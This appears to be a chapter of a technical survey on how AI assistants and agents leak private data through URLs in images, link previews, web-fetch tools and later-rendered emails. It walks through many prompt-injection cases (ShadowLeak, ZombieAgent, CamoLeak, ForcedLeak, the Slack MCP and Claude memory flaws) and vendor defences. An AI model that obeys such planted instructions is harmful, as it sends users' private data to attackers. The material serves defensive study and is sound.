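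Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products and has an interest in saying so, but the claim has some support, because the classifier that missed EchoLeak's email also failed to stop any of the ReLeak attacks. By then Copilot could also create files and run code, which gave the researchers two more ways to send data out.

### Redirects, signed addresses and a lapsed domain

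Similar problems have affected other companies, including some whose approved domains were doing nothing obviously risky.

HackedGPT, a November 2025 disclosure by the security firm Tenable, explains that the check OpenAI had added to ChatGPT after Rehberger's reports accepted any address on Bing's domain. Links in Bing's search results go first to Bing, which records the click and redirects the visitor to the site, so a Bing link to an attacker's page passed the check. Only Microsoft can edit these links, so Tenable couldn't add private text to one, but it showed that the choice of which links appeared in the answer could still leak data.

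CamoLeak, which Legit Security disclosed in October 2025, affected GitHub Copilot Chat. GitHub shows images from outside sites through its own proxy, Camo, partly so that those sites don't learn who is viewing them. The proxy accepts only addresses with a valid GitHub signature, so a model can't make it fetch a newly invented address. Legit Security obtained signed addresses in advance by ordinary means. Instructions hidden in a proposed code change then made the assistant load some of these addresses, chosen according to the victim's private code. This method was slow, but it could leak an access key. The finding led GitHub to switch off images in Copilot Chat.

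Signatures work well against the simple attack, in which the private data appears in the address. CamoLeak and Tenable's finding show that a fixed set of addresses can still carry information if an outsider can see which ones a browser requests. Approving exact addresses therefore limits how fast data can leak but may not stop the leak.

ForcedLeak affected Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. Noma Security reported it in July 2025 and published it that September. Salesforce customers can put a form on their website for people interested in their products, and an outsider could hide instructions in an enquiry that an agent later processed. The agent's answer could include images from domains approved in Salesforce's CSP. One of those domains had expired, and Noma bought it for about $5. Because the CSP still allowed the domain, the browser would then send customer data to Noma's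 server without a relay or redirect. Salesforce recovered the domain and on 8 September began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output.

### Judging a request by its first destination

In most of these cases, the software that allowed the request used the first server's name to judge where the data would end up. In EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak's image attack, that server passed the data on. GitHub's proxy did the same with addresses that GitHub had signed, and Bing's links redirected the visitor. In ForcedLeak, the data went straight to its final destination, a domain on the approved list that no longer belonged to the company that had put it there.

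Developers can reduce the problem by putting fewer and simpler services on the allow-list. A chat window could load product pictures from a server that only stores files and can't fetch anything. That server should have its own domain, separate from the company's search and preview services. Varonis advises companies to review their lists for domains that fetch addresses supplied by users. Companies have to repeat this review because another team may add such a feature to an approved domain without knowing that a chat product depends on that domain. The review can also catch unused domains before their registration lapses.

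Relay operators can do more, because they control the final outgoing request. They could start by rejecting requests from unexpected callers. The Teams preview service existed for Teams, so it could have rejected image requests from Copilot's page. Browsers usually indicate which site a request comes from, and the relay can also require a short-lived token that only its intended application can obtain. These checks are easy to add when the relay has one purpose. They are harder for Bing's image search, which is meant to be open to everyone, so it may be easier to move that feature to a domain that no chat product approves.

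A relay can also restrict which addresses it will fetch. Reddy and Gujral suggest a proxy that accepts only signed addresses with an expiry time. If the application signs every image address in the model's answer, it will sign the attacker's as well, so it needs another basis for signing. It could sign addresses that were already in the user's documents, much as OpenAI checks whether an address already exists on the public web. Tying each signature to one user and one document would make it harder for an outsider to collect signed addresses in advance, as Legit Security did.

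A service removes more of the risk if it copies an outside picture when someone first posts it and shows everyone the copy. Later views then don't cause any outside request, so the picture's owner can't tell who looked at it or in what order. This would have prevented CamoLeak, as long as the proxy never went back to the original server. But some pictures are supposed to change, such as the badges on software projects that show whether the latest tests passed. The operator could update its copies of these on a fixed schedule that doesn't depend on who views them.

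Reddy and Gujral also recommend that proxies block private network addresses, limit redirects, and cap the size and duration of each fetch. Blocking private addresses mainly protects the operator's own network and wouldn't have stopped any of the leaks described here. Limiting redirects is more relevant, because a proxy that checks only the first address has the same weakness that Tenable found in ChatGPT. The proxy should check the address of each redirect before following it.

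A relay's operator can use its logs to match a request from the victim's network with the request the relay then sends to the attacker. The victim's employer sees only a connection to a trusted service, and the attacker sees only a request from that service. The operator could search for a burst of requests to a newly registered domain, or for long and unusual text in addresses that arrive from a chat product. This search would also flag many harmless addresses, and some data would already have leaked by the time it raised an alarm. It would be most useful after a report like Aim Labs' or Cato's, when the operator knows what to look for and customers want to know whether anyone used the flaw against them.

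## Link previews in messaging apps

The Teams service that passed on EchoLeak's request normally makes link previews. To make one, a messaging app fetches the linked page and shows its title and picture, a process developers also call unfurling. An AI agent that posts in such an app can cause a fetch by including a link in its message, without writing an image. If the app company's server makes the request, there is no browser to enforce a CSP.

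### How an app makes a preview

Slack's *Unfurling links in messages*, a guide for developers, describes how the widely used workplace app creates link previews. When someone posts a full web address, Slack's servers fetch the page and look in its code for a title, description and picture that the website's owner has supplied for previews. Slack shows these under the message. Because Slack handles pictures, video and audio differently from pages of text, its servers have to fetch every address in a message to find out what kind of content it leads to.

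Slack therefore sends the request before it can determine whether there is a preview to show. Slack's *Share links and set preview preferences* lists several reasons a preview might not appear, including that the page has no preview data, which Slack can discover only by requesting the page. A user who sees a plain link can't conclude that nothing fetched it. One link can also cause several requests. In Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory*, Rehberger reports that a link to an image brought requests from three Slack programs, so the server received the contents of the address more than once.

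### Which machine opens the link

*Link Previews* (Mysk and Bakry, 2020) sorted popular iPhone and Android messaging apps by which machine opens a link to generate its preview.

| Who opens the link | Apps in 2020 | Main concern in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The sender's device | iMessage, Signal, Viber, WhatsApp | The website learns the sender's IP address |
| The recipient's device | Two apps that the study did not name | The website learns the recipient's IP address, and so their rough location, before they tap anything |
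| The app company's server | Discord, Facebook Messenger, Google Hangouts, Instagram, LINE, LinkedIn, Slack, Twitter, Zoom and one unnamed app | The company may keep a copy of a private document |
| Nobody | Threema, TikTok, WeChat, and Signal with previews turned off | None |

Mysk thought the worst arrangement was for the recipient's device to fetch the link, and the developers of the two unnamed apps that did this had fixed it or were working on a fix. Fetching through a company server doesn't expose anyone's IP address, but it gives the company access to whatever the link leads to. Slack's servers downloaded up to 50 MB of any file, enough for most documents, though Slack said it kept previews for only about 30 minutes. When Mysk and Bakry sent a link to a 2.6 GB file through Instagram, Facebook's servers downloaded it several times, for a total of about 24.7 GB. LINE encrypted messages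 so that only the sender and recipient could read them, but its app sent the links in those messages to a LINE server to make previews.

By February 2021, Facebook had turned off previews in Messenger and Instagram chats for users in Europe. Slack's servers still fetch links for previews, according to its current developer guide. Telegram, which isn't in the table, appears to work the same way, since PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* lists a Telegram bot among the programs that requested previews in its 2026 test.

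### What changes when a model writes the link

Mysk and Bakry were fairly comfortable with apps that open the link on the sender's device, because people presumably trust the links they send. That reasoning fails when an AI agent sends a link because it followed instructions hidden in a document. Neither the agent's operator nor its user chose the link, and the app may fetch it before either of them sees it.

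The data at risk is also different. In 2020 the concern was chat users' IP addresses or the contents of the linked page. A manipulated agent can put private text into the link's URL, and a company server that hides the user's IP address will still pass that text on. Only an app that makes no preview keeps the text private until someone clicks.

Link previews can leak data without a click. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* (Willison, 20 August 2024) describes PromptArmor's finding that an attacker could get Slack's AI search feature to show a link with private data in its address. The data leaked only if the user clicked the link. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 21 August 2024) covers Rehberger's warning about previews, which Willison had not previously thought of as a way to leak data. An app like Slack requests the link's address to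 build the preview when the message is posted, even if nobody is reading the channel.

As with EchoLeak's relay, the operator may have no record of the outside request. Even if a company's firewall lets its agent connect only to Slack, Slack's servers can still contact the outside website from their own network. If the agent's machine made the preview instead, as the sender's device did for iMessage and WhatsApp in 2020, the same firewall would block the request. Previews made on the app's servers best protect people's IP addresses, but they make this leak harder for an agent's operator to control.

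### The flaw in Anthropic's Slack server

Rehberger found a working example in software from Anthropic. When Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI applications to outside tools and data, it also published several example servers, programs that each offer a model a set of tools. One let a model read and post Slack messages, and it left Slack's link previews on for everything the model posted.

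Embrace The Red describes two demonstrations. In one, a developer asked the programming agent Claude Code to analyse a source file that contained hidden instructions. The agent read an access key from another file on the developer's computer and posted a link containing the key to Slack. Slack's servers then requested the link. In the other, a user asked the Claude Desktop app to summarise a document and post the summary to their team. The posted message included a link containing the latest message from a different Slack channel.

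In the second demonstration, the message went to a private channel. An administrator can limit the server to a single private channel, which restricts who can read the message but doesn't affect what Slack's servers do with the links in it. This flaw is easy to overlook because letting the agent post without asking seems safe when only colleagues can read the result. Most AI applications ask before they use a tool, but Rehberger expects many users to stop requiring this as they come to rely on a model.

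Rehberger reported the problem to Anthropic on 27 May 2025. Anthropic archived the server two days later, and he couldn't tell whether his report had prompted this. Archiving meant that Anthropic would not release a fix, although the server still had more than 14,000 downloads a week. He estimated that tens of thousands of installations could be vulnerable. Downloads are a rough guide to the number of installations, because automated systems may download the same package repeatedly. An installation is at risk only if the agent also has private data and reads untrusted content.

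Anthropic agreed to publication but seemed unlikely to issue an identifier for the flaw. The security company VulnCheck issued one, CVE-2025-34072, and the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published the record on 2 July. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling* lists every default deployment as affected.

VulnCheck gave the flaw a CVSS score of 9.3 (critical), while Rehberger gave it 7.5 (high). NVD's *CVE-2025-34072 Detail* (2025) shows VulnCheck's score but none from NVD. VulnCheck assumed that an attack could seriously damage or disable other systems, but the public description mentions only the loss of private data. A stolen access key might lead to such damage, if the agent can read one. The copy of the record in GCVE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025) includes a more moderate assessment: a demonstration exists, attackers can't readily automate the attack,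 and the technical impact is partial. This assessment fits the published demonstrations better than the 9.3 score does.

### OpenClaw on Telegram

In February 2026, PromptArmor reported the same weakness in OpenClaw, an agent that people run themselves and talk to through messaging apps. OpenClaw's ordinary replies are messages in an app that fetches links, so the agent doesn't have to use a tool to post a message, as it did with Anthropic's Slack server. If a hostile web page gets the agent to put private data in a link, Telegram requests that link to make a preview. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw's default Telegram settings allowed this.

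OpenClaw has other protections, but they address different problems. By default, according to OpenClaw's *Telegram* documentation, a stranger who messages the agent privately can't use it until the owner approves a pairing code. This stops strangers from instructing the agent directly, but hostile text can still arrive in a page the agent reads for its owner. OpenClaw also answers Telegram messages through Telegram, so the model doesn't choose which messaging app carries its reply. But Telegram generates the preview itself, and as with the private Slack channel, the data can leave from a conversation the owner has approved.

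The same documentation, which refers to a release from April 2026, still lists link previews as on by default. One setting turns them off. PromptArmor reported that its test website stopped receiving data after the user changed that setting.

### What PromptArmor's public test can show

PromptArmor invited readers to test other combinations of agent and app using a website that logged preview requests, along with any data in the URL. After following the instructions, testers could find their own entry in the log and "claim" it by naming the agent responsible. They could also report that an agent had not produced a preview. PromptArmor used these reports to chart the riskiest combinations and those that seemed safe, and has since closed the test. In *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews*, Apostol names Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio (Microsoft's tool for building agents),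 Slack and Discord among the platforms the research identified as at risk.

A logged request is good evidence that some software fetched an address, and the preview program's name in the request usually indicates which app the program belongs to. The log can't show whether an agent wrote the link, or which agent did, since a person could have pasted it into the chat. PromptArmor relied on the tester for that information.

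Reports of safe combinations are weaker evidence because there is no logged request to compare them with. A tester might have turned previews off and forgotten, or the agent might have declined to write the link. Timing could also matter. For example, Slack doesn't expand a link already posted in the same conversation within the past hour, so a second attempt could look different from the first.

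The number of reports is also not a reliable measure of how common the problem is, because the testers were self-selected and a popular agent will collect more reports than an obscure one with the same settings. The test measured only whether an app previewed a model's link. It didn't measure whether an attacker could get a particular agent to write a harmful link, which depends on the model and on what it reads. The results are most useful as a reason for people who run one of the listed combinations to check their own settings.

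### Turning previews off

Slack lets developers turn off previews for each message they post. In August 2024, Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* recommended this for any Slack app that posts a model's answers. One setting controls previews of text pages and another controls previews of pictures, video and audio, so a developer who turns off only one leaves previews on for the other kind of content. With both off, Slack doesn't request the linked address at all.

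This fix takes very little work. Rehberger's suggested patch for Anthropic's server added the two settings to the functions that post messages and replies. But developers have to know about the problem, and his advice had been public for nine months when he reported the problem in that server. Slack's guide now also suggests that developers consider turning previews off for messages from a language model, but previews are still on by default for messages from apps.

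Slack has some reason to keep that default, because many apps post links that people want previewed, such as news stories or support tickets, and Slack can't easily tell which messages a model wrote. It could ask developers to declare whether an app posts model-written messages when they register it, and turn previews off for those apps unless the developer objects. That would protect users of agents whose developers don't know about unfurling.

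Slack also has a preview setting for users, but it shouldn't count as a defence. Slack presents it as a way to stop seeing previews, with exceptions for some apps, and doesn't promise that its servers will stop requesting links. If colleagues in the same channel still have previews on, Slack has to fetch the page for them anyway. Users can also remove a preview after it appears, but by then Slack has already requested the link.

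PromptArmor would like messaging companies to offer preview settings for individual chats and channels, so that a company could create "LLM-safe channels". An administrator could then protect a channel once, regardless of which agents post there or how carefully their developers wrote them. This would be particularly helpful with abandoned software like Anthropic's Slack server, which everyone who runs it must otherwise fix separately. However, people in the channel would also lose previews of each other's links, and the app would still fetch an agent's link if someone copied it into an ordinary channel.

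PromptArmor says messaging companies should make link preview settings available, and agent developers should use them or let users choose. This division of responsibility seems right. A messaging company can't know what private data an agent has access to, while the agent's developer knows, or at least knows that there may be some. Developers are therefore the obvious people to act first on Slack and Telegram, where they can already turn previews off. Where an app has no such setting, the developer can only remove links from the agent's messages or choose another app.

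For teams that want some previews, Rehberger also suggests having the agent's software allow them only for approved domains. An agent could then still show the titles of the company's own documents when it posts links to them. The approved domains must be chosen as carefully as those in a CSP, because an approved site that forwards requests would undo the protection. He recommends leaving previews off unless someone has set up a list of approved domains.

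None of these settings stops a person from clicking the link, and software that handles an emailed copy of the message may have its own rules about what to load.

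## Web pages that an agent opens by itself

Many assistants can look things up on the web. The model passes an address to a tool, the tool fetches the page, and the page's text goes into the model's context. Every fetch also reveals the model's chosen address to a web server, and that address can contain private data, just as an image's address can. The tool can therefore send information out, even though developers often describe it as read-only because it can't post a comment, buy anything or delete a file.

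### Why reading a page also sends data

Developers can add Anthropic's web fetch tool to applications built on Claude. Some business customers use the tool under terms that stop Anthropic from keeping their data, but Anthropic warns them in its documentation that website owners may still keep anything they receive in a web address.

When an agent fetches a web page, the model reads it, so the site's owner can use the page to give the model more instructions or new links to follow. The model's next request can then depend on what the owner has just sent. This isn't normally possible with an image in an answer, because the browser shows the image to the user without sending it to the model.

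As with many link previews, the request usually comes from a company's servers, so an employer's web filter can't block it. Blocking all unfamiliar addresses would make the feature much less useful, because people use research tools to find pages they don't already know.

### ShadowLeak

ChatGPT's Deep Research, which OpenAI launched in February 2025, reads sources for five to 30 minutes and then writes a report. Users can also give it access to their email and documents. *ShadowLeak*, by the security firm Radware, describes how the firm's researchers used an email to make the agent leak its user's data.

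In the demonstration, the user asked the agent to research the day's emails about a new employee. One of them was the attacker's message about a staff restructuring, which OpenAI later used to illustrate social engineering. The agent found the employee's name and home address in a genuine email from the HR department. It then put both into a URL and opened it, without anything appearing on the user's screen.

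Many of Radware's early attempts failed. The agent refused direct requests to send personal data, and it searched online for suspicious addresses instead of opening them. Sometimes it opened the address but left out the personal data. The researchers revised the email repeatedly, using the parts of the model's reasoning that ChatGPT displayed, until the attack worked every time in their tests.

OpenAI reports a 50% success rate for the email it published. Both figures may be accurate, because Radware had several working versions and found that the agent's restrictions didn't always work the same way.

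Radware contrasted ShadowLeak with leaks through images, which OpenAI already restricted by checking image addresses. Radware observed no comparable limit on where Deep Research could send requests. OpenAI had therefore launched Deep Research without equivalent protection, more than a year after introducing its first image check.

David Aviv, Radware's chief technology officer, said victims had no way to know about the theft. That seems right for users and their employers, but OpenAI was better able to detect it because its own servers made the request. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers and acknowledged it on 3 September.

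Radware suggests removing hidden text from emails before an agent reads them. This would help against instructions in white letters on a white background, but not against a plausible message in ordinary text. The firm considers it more effective to check whether the agent's actions still fit the user's request, a kind of protection it sells.

### ZombieAgent

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI allowed ChatGPT to open links only as they appeared in an email or document, with nothing added. This blocks the simple leak, in which the agent adds private data to an address, because an attacker who writes the address in advance doesn't yet have that data.

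Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how Zvika Babo, one of the ShadowLeak researchers, still got data out while ChatGPT followed OpenAI's rule against changing addresses. The attacker's email supplied a set of complete addresses, and the agent's choice of which ones to open revealed the data. The rule allowed this because it applied regardless of who had written the addresses. GitHub's signed image addresses had the same weakness in CamoLeak.

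The user only had to ask ChatGPT to do something with their Gmail account. Radware also got data out through images in the user's browser, but less reliably. In another version, a file the user shared planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory, the notes it keeps between conversations. ChatGPT then leaked data before answering each new message, even in later chats. OpenAI had tried to keep memory separate from connected accounts such as Gmail, but the separation was incomplete.

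Radware also showed that an attacker could collect other people's addresses from the inbox and send them the same email, so the attack could spread through a company. Altering ChatGPT's memory could do harm without leaking anything. In one test, the researchers changed a user's stored medical history, and ChatGPT gave dangerous advice as a result.

Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* dates the fix to 16 December, 81 days later. According to Ars Technica's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* (2026), OpenAI barred ChatGPT from opening links that came from emails unless they were in a well-known public index. An attacker could no longer get an address opened just by putting it in a message.

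### Claude's memory

Anthropic had a similar rule for Claude, whose fetch tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. Willison (2025) thought the ban on addresses composed by the model gave the most protection, since common attacks tell the model to compose one. But he also pointed out that the tool accepts any address in the user's message, and many applications paste outside documents into that message before the model receives it.

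In *The Memory Heist*, the developer Ayush Paul (2026) describes a different gap, which he found while testing the Claude app. The app keeps a summary of the user's recent conversations and can search older ones. Paul first asked Claude to open a page on his site with his name in the address, but the tool refused. It accepted addresses from the user's message, from search results, and from links on pages it had already fetched.

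Accepting links from fetched pages let Claude browse much as a person does, but it also let a site's owner decide which addresses Claude could open next. On Paul's site, the links Claude followed revealed his name, his employer and his home town, which is a common answer to a security question, while the conversation on the screen looked harmless. Paul also needed a convincing pretext, because Claude recognized cruder attempts. The one that worked imitated a familiar security check.

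Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, adds that the site showed the hostile text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who opened the page to check it would have seen nothing wrong. Anthropic fixed the flaw by removing the tool's ability to follow links from pages it had fetched. It paid Paul no bounty, saying its own staff had already identified the problem.

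The change makes Claude less convenient. If a government web page links to a report, for example, Claude can open the report only if a search also finds it or the user pastes in the link.

Developers who build on Claude have to make this choice themselves. Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, the Chinese edition of its developer documentation, still listed links from earlier fetches as an allowed source of addresses in November 2026. Developers can switch off each source separately, and those whose applications hold private data have good reason to switch this one off. They can also exclude particular tools, which is useful because some repeat text the model wrote, and an address in that text would then count as coming from the conversation.

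The developer tool also rejects addresses longer than 250 characters, which reduces how much data a single request can carry. It refuses addresses that seem to contain a password or access key, unless the developer or user supplied that secret directly. This second check doesn't catch a name or home town, because neither looks like a secret.

Anthropic acknowledges that some risk remains, and advises developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive. This advice is sound, but it rules out many of the assistants people most want, including any that reads their email and looks things up online.

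### Atlassian Rovo and AI browsers

Some agents lacked even a ban on opening addresses written by the model. Atlassian's Rovo agent works across the company's business software, including Jira for tracking tasks and Confluence for storing shared documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published in August 2026, describes a user who uploads a planning guide found online and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Instructions hidden in the guide cause Rovo to put the contents of tickets and documents into a web address and open it.

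Rovo's own tool for retrieving pages makes this request, so the user's browser isn't involved. PromptArmor found that Rovo also loads images in its answers, which gives an attacker a second way to get the data out. Fixing only one would leave the other open.

Administrators can turn off web search in Rovo for a whole organisation, but this doesn't remove the tool that opens pages. An administrator who turned off web search could reasonably have believed that Rovo no longer contacted outside websites. A setting that blocked all outside requests would be easier to understand and would have stopped this leak.

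Users were unlikely to notice the problem, because someone who reopened the chat later would see Rovo's suggestions for their tickets and no trace of the request. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 23 May. Atlassian thanked the firm and assigned a case number, but sent nothing further in more than two months, and Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its findings.

AI browsers, in which an agent controls the browser itself, can also reach any account the user has logged in to. In *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, Willison describes tests by Brave, which makes a competing browser. When Brave's researchers directed an AI browser called Fellou to a hostile page, it opened the user's Gmail, read the title of a recent email, and sent the title to another site in a URL. In Perplexity's Comet browser, nearly invisible text in a screenshot led the agent to look up the user's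 email address and send it out the same way. Willison couldn't tell from Brave's account whether either company had fixed the flaw.

### How ChatGPT's address check changed

OpenAI's present defence developed from the image check it introduced in December 2023. Before loading an image, the ChatGPT web app checked with an OpenAI server that the address was safe. Rehberger reported on Embrace The Red that the check accepted one image on his site but rejected another with an almost identical address.

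Willison called the approach half-baked and expected a creative attacker to get data past it. Rehberger was more positive and thought a central check would help OpenAI spot attacks, because OpenAI could see in its records which addresses ChatGPT had checked. But he wanted the check to run on OpenAI's servers instead of in each app, so that it would cover all of ChatGPT's apps.

By October 2024, Rehberger had found that the check trusted some entire domains. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes one that Microsoft uses for cloud storage. Anyone can open an account there and log the requests it receives, so an outsider could use the trusted domain to collect private data. Rehberger reported this to OpenAI that month and found in 2025 that the method still worked. Tenable (2025) also got past the check and listed the problem as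 unresolved in its advisory at the time of publication.

| Date | What OpenAI's software allowed | Weakness that researchers reported |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Images that passed an undisclosed check | The results were inconsistent, and the iPhone app had no check |
| October 2024 | Any address on certain trusted domains | Outsiders could read the logs of accounts on a trusted domain |
| After the ShadowLeak fix of August 2025 | Links that the agent opened without changing them | An attacker could write the links |
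| January 2026 | Addresses already seen on the public web | The choice of page can still reveal a little |

The last two rows may overlap. Rehberger dates OpenAI's newer protections to around August 2025, but Ars Technica connects the public index with the later ZombieAgent fix. OpenAI may have introduced the check in different parts of ChatGPT at different times, which would explain why Radware could still get ChatGPT to open an unlisted link in September.

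### The public-URL check, step by step

In January 2026, OpenAI described the current rule in a blog post and a paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. OpenAI reasons that an address that already exists on the public web, independently of any user's conversation, is much less likely to contain that user's private data. It applies this reasoning in four steps.

1. A crawler, a program that explores the web as a search engine does, records the addresses of public pages and images. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
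2. When an agent is about to fetch an address automatically, OpenAI's software looks for the same address in the crawler's records.
3. If there is an exact match, the agent can fetch the address without asking.
4. If there is no match, the software tells the agent to try another website, or shows the user a warning and waits for a decision.

In the Heron example, the crawler couldn't have come across an address containing the confidential project's name, so ChatGPT wouldn't have fetched that address automatically. ChatGPT might have fetched the same logo from an address without the name, but then the server's owner would have learned nothing about the project.

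The crawler's independence matters because a crawler that collected addresses from ChatGPT's own traffic might record an unverified link after a user approved it, along with any private data in the link. The software would treat that link as public from then on.

The match has to be exact because a small addition to an address can carry data. A check that ignored the query, as a CSP does, would have accepted the Heron address as long as the logo's address without the query was public.

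The warning tells the user that the link isn't verified and may share information from the conversation with another site. It also shows the address, which the user can open or copy. This gives people more information for deciding than Claude's old "Show Image" button did. When an agent works for half an hour while its user does something else, trying another website will often be more practical than waiting for the user to answer.

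The software compares addresses and does not rely on the model to judge whether a request looks safe. The check can therefore still work when an attacker has manipulated the model, which is the situation OpenAI designed it for.

### Why exact addresses are safer than trusted domains

OpenAI considered relying on a list of well-known sites but decided this wasn't enough, because many respectable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, as Bing's links did in Tenable's attack. OpenAI also worried about false alarms, since people visit many sites that wouldn't be on the list and may learn to click through warnings if they see too many.

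Data can also leak through a well-known domain that is working as its owner intended, because strangers can have accounts there. Superhuman, an email application, allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google's online forms. Willison describes how a hostile email made Superhuman's assistant submit the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker's form. Google's code editor Antigravity limited its browsing agent to a list of domains, but the default list included a service that lets anyone set up a page and record the requests it receives.

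An exact match avoids these problems because the model can't add anything to the address. A trusted site may still redirect the request or store it in a stranger's account, but the address contains nothing from the conversation. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to investigate every service a large company runs on its domains.

This protection works only if the address is the one part of the request that the model controls. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent that works with a user's files, could contact only certain domains. One of them was Anthropic's service for developers, and PromptArmor showed that an attacker could make the agent upload files to the attacker's account there. Checking the address for an exact public match wouldn't have been enough, because the data was in the uploaded files. An agent that can upload files or fill in forms needs separate limits on what it sends.

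OpenAI's exact-matching rule will also treat many useful, harmless addresses as unverified because they weren't public in advance. A travel site may create a new address for each combination of cities and dates, and a page published this morning may not be in the index yet. The rule could cause some of the warning fatigue that OpenAI hoped to avoid, unless the agent can usually find another source.

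### What the check doesn't guarantee

OpenAI promises only that the agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the URLs it fetches. It doesn't promise that the page is trustworthy or free of hostile instructions. A public page can still mislead the model or try to trick the user, and the agent may then cause harm through another tool.

Even when the promise holds, the agent's choice of page can leak information. If an agent opens a public page about a rare disease, the site's owner can guess that someone has been asking about it, even though the address contains nothing about that person. CamoLeak showed that an attacker can also exploit such choices deliberately. Rehberger notes on Embrace The Red that OpenAI acknowledges this limit in its paper.

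He thinks small amounts of information are still fairly easy to leak this way, though harder than before. A small leak can be serious if the secret is short, such as whether a company has decided to accept a takeover offer. It matters less for a long document, which would take many visits to reveal.

Rehberger also understands that ChatGPT treats an address as safe for the rest of a chat if the user entered it. This makes sense when users type in the address of a page they want to read, but they also paste in whole documents, as in Samoilenko's original attack, and those can contain links they have never looked at. If the exception covers pasted text, it has much the same gap that Willison identified in Claude's tool.

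### Rehberger's additions and the problem of adoption

Rehberger suggests two ways to reduce the remaining leak. OpenAI could keep a copy of each fetched page, even for a few minutes, and use the copy if the agent requests the page again. Or it could stop the agent from visiting the same address more than once in a session. Either way, the site's owner would see only the first visit and learn less from the pattern of requests. He hadn't tested whether ChatGPT already does either.

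Keeping a copy seems the better choice, because the agent can still reread a page it needs. The main drawback is that the copy may be slightly out of date, which matters for live prices but not for most articles. Neither measure prevents a leak through visits to different pages. A cap on the total number of fetches would help with that. Anthropic lets developers set one, but there is no limit by default. Research agents often need to read many pages, so a cap low enough to prevent most leaks might also make them much less useful.

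Rehberger was referring to this check when he warned that a company's own developers may overlook a good defence. Deep Research partly supports his warning, because it started without a comparable limit on page fetches. By March 2026, OpenAI had extended the check to searches and page visits in Deep Research, and to page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser.

OpenAI could make such gaps less likely by sending all of its agents' web requests through one service that always applies the check. New features would then be protected by default, and developers would have to ask for an exception to skip the check.

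Other companies may find OpenAI's approach hard to copy because few have their own web index. They could still adopt the simpler rule that an agent can't open an address it has written itself. That rule would have stopped the leak through Rovo's page tool, and Anthropic had publicly described the rule almost a year before PromptArmor published its findings.

In June 2026, OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode for people who want more protection. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed it because it limits the outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker. Hostile instructions in an uploaded file or a saved copy of a web page can still reach the model in this mode and make its answers wrong.

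## Notifications, emails and logs shown after the answer

OpenAI's address check and Lockdown Mode cover requests that ChatGPT's own software makes, but not requests from other programs that display the same text later. Suppose a chat window prints the Heron image as plain text and loads nothing, so the project's name stays private. If the user then asks the assistant to email them the summary, their mail program may treat the same text as an image and request the logo. Software that copies answers into a log, support ticket or shared document can create the same risk.

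When rendering is delayed, months can pass between a model writing an address and a program requesting it. The request may come from the computer of someone who has never used the assistant, such as a developer or a colleague who received a forwarded copy. To prevent leaks, developers therefore have to consider every program that might display the model's text, including programs that other companies run.

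### Tracking images in email

Email had this problem long before AI assistants. Many emails are written in HTML, like web pages, and can load pictures from the sender's server. The sender can give each recipient's picture a different web address. When a mail program requests that address, the sender learns that this person has opened the message, and when. The picture is often a single transparent pixel, like the one Samoilenko used against ChatGPT.

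Developers of mail programs treated such tracking images as a privacy threat, and many programs asked users before loading external content. *Efail* (Poddebniak, Dresen and colleagues, 2018) showed that attackers could also use the same requests to obtain the text of encrypted emails.

### How EFAIL exposed encrypted messages

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only its sender and recipients can read it, even if someone breaks into the mail server. The EFAIL attack affected OpenPGP and S/MIME, the two main standards for encrypting email this way. The attacker alters a copy of an encrypted message, perhaps one stolen years ago, and sends it to somebody who can decrypt it. That person's mail program decrypts the message and loads outside content from an address that now includes the private text.

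The simplest version exploited mail programs that joined separate parts of a message into one HTML page. This put the attacker's HTML next to the victim's decrypted text, much as an outsider's email and a company's files sit together in a model's context. Poddebniak and colleagues found five programs that an attacker could exploit directly this way. Apple's mail programs for the Mac and iPhone loaded pictures without asking, so opening the message was enough to leak the text. The others, including Thunderbird, required some further action from the user.

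A second version relied on older encryption methods that let an attacker change parts of a message without knowing the key. It worked better against S/MIME, where one email could expose up to 500 others, than against OpenPGP, where about one attempt in three succeeded. The researchers report on their website, EFAIL, that 25 of the 35 S/MIME programs and 10 of the 28 OpenPGP programs they tested had some way for the text to leak.

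Some specialists thought the researchers had blamed the wrong software. Robert J. Hansen, quoted in Security Affairs, called EFAIL an attack on "broken email clients" that ignored warnings from GnuPG, a widely used OpenPGP program. His criticism is well founded for OpenPGP, since several mail programs detected altered messages but displayed them anyway. It fits S/MIME less well, because a mail program could follow that standard correctly and still be vulnerable.

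Vendors released fixes, but other researchers soon found ways around the fixes in Thunderbird and Apple Mail. Drafts of the S/MIME and OpenPGP standards then adopted some of the EFAIL team's recommendations. The S/MIME draft warned developers to treat the parts of a mixed message as coming from different sources, and the OpenPGP draft said that programs shouldn't let users see text that had failed the check for alterations.

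For people who couldn't wait, the researchers recommended turning off HTML in the mail program or, better, decrypting messages in a separate application that couldn't load anything. They also pointed out that one careful user can't protect a conversation alone, because everyone in it can decrypt the messages and an attacker can target whoever has the weakest mail program. Similarly, once several programs have copies of a model's answer, a single one that loads outside images is enough for a leak.

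### What mail providers do about outside pictures

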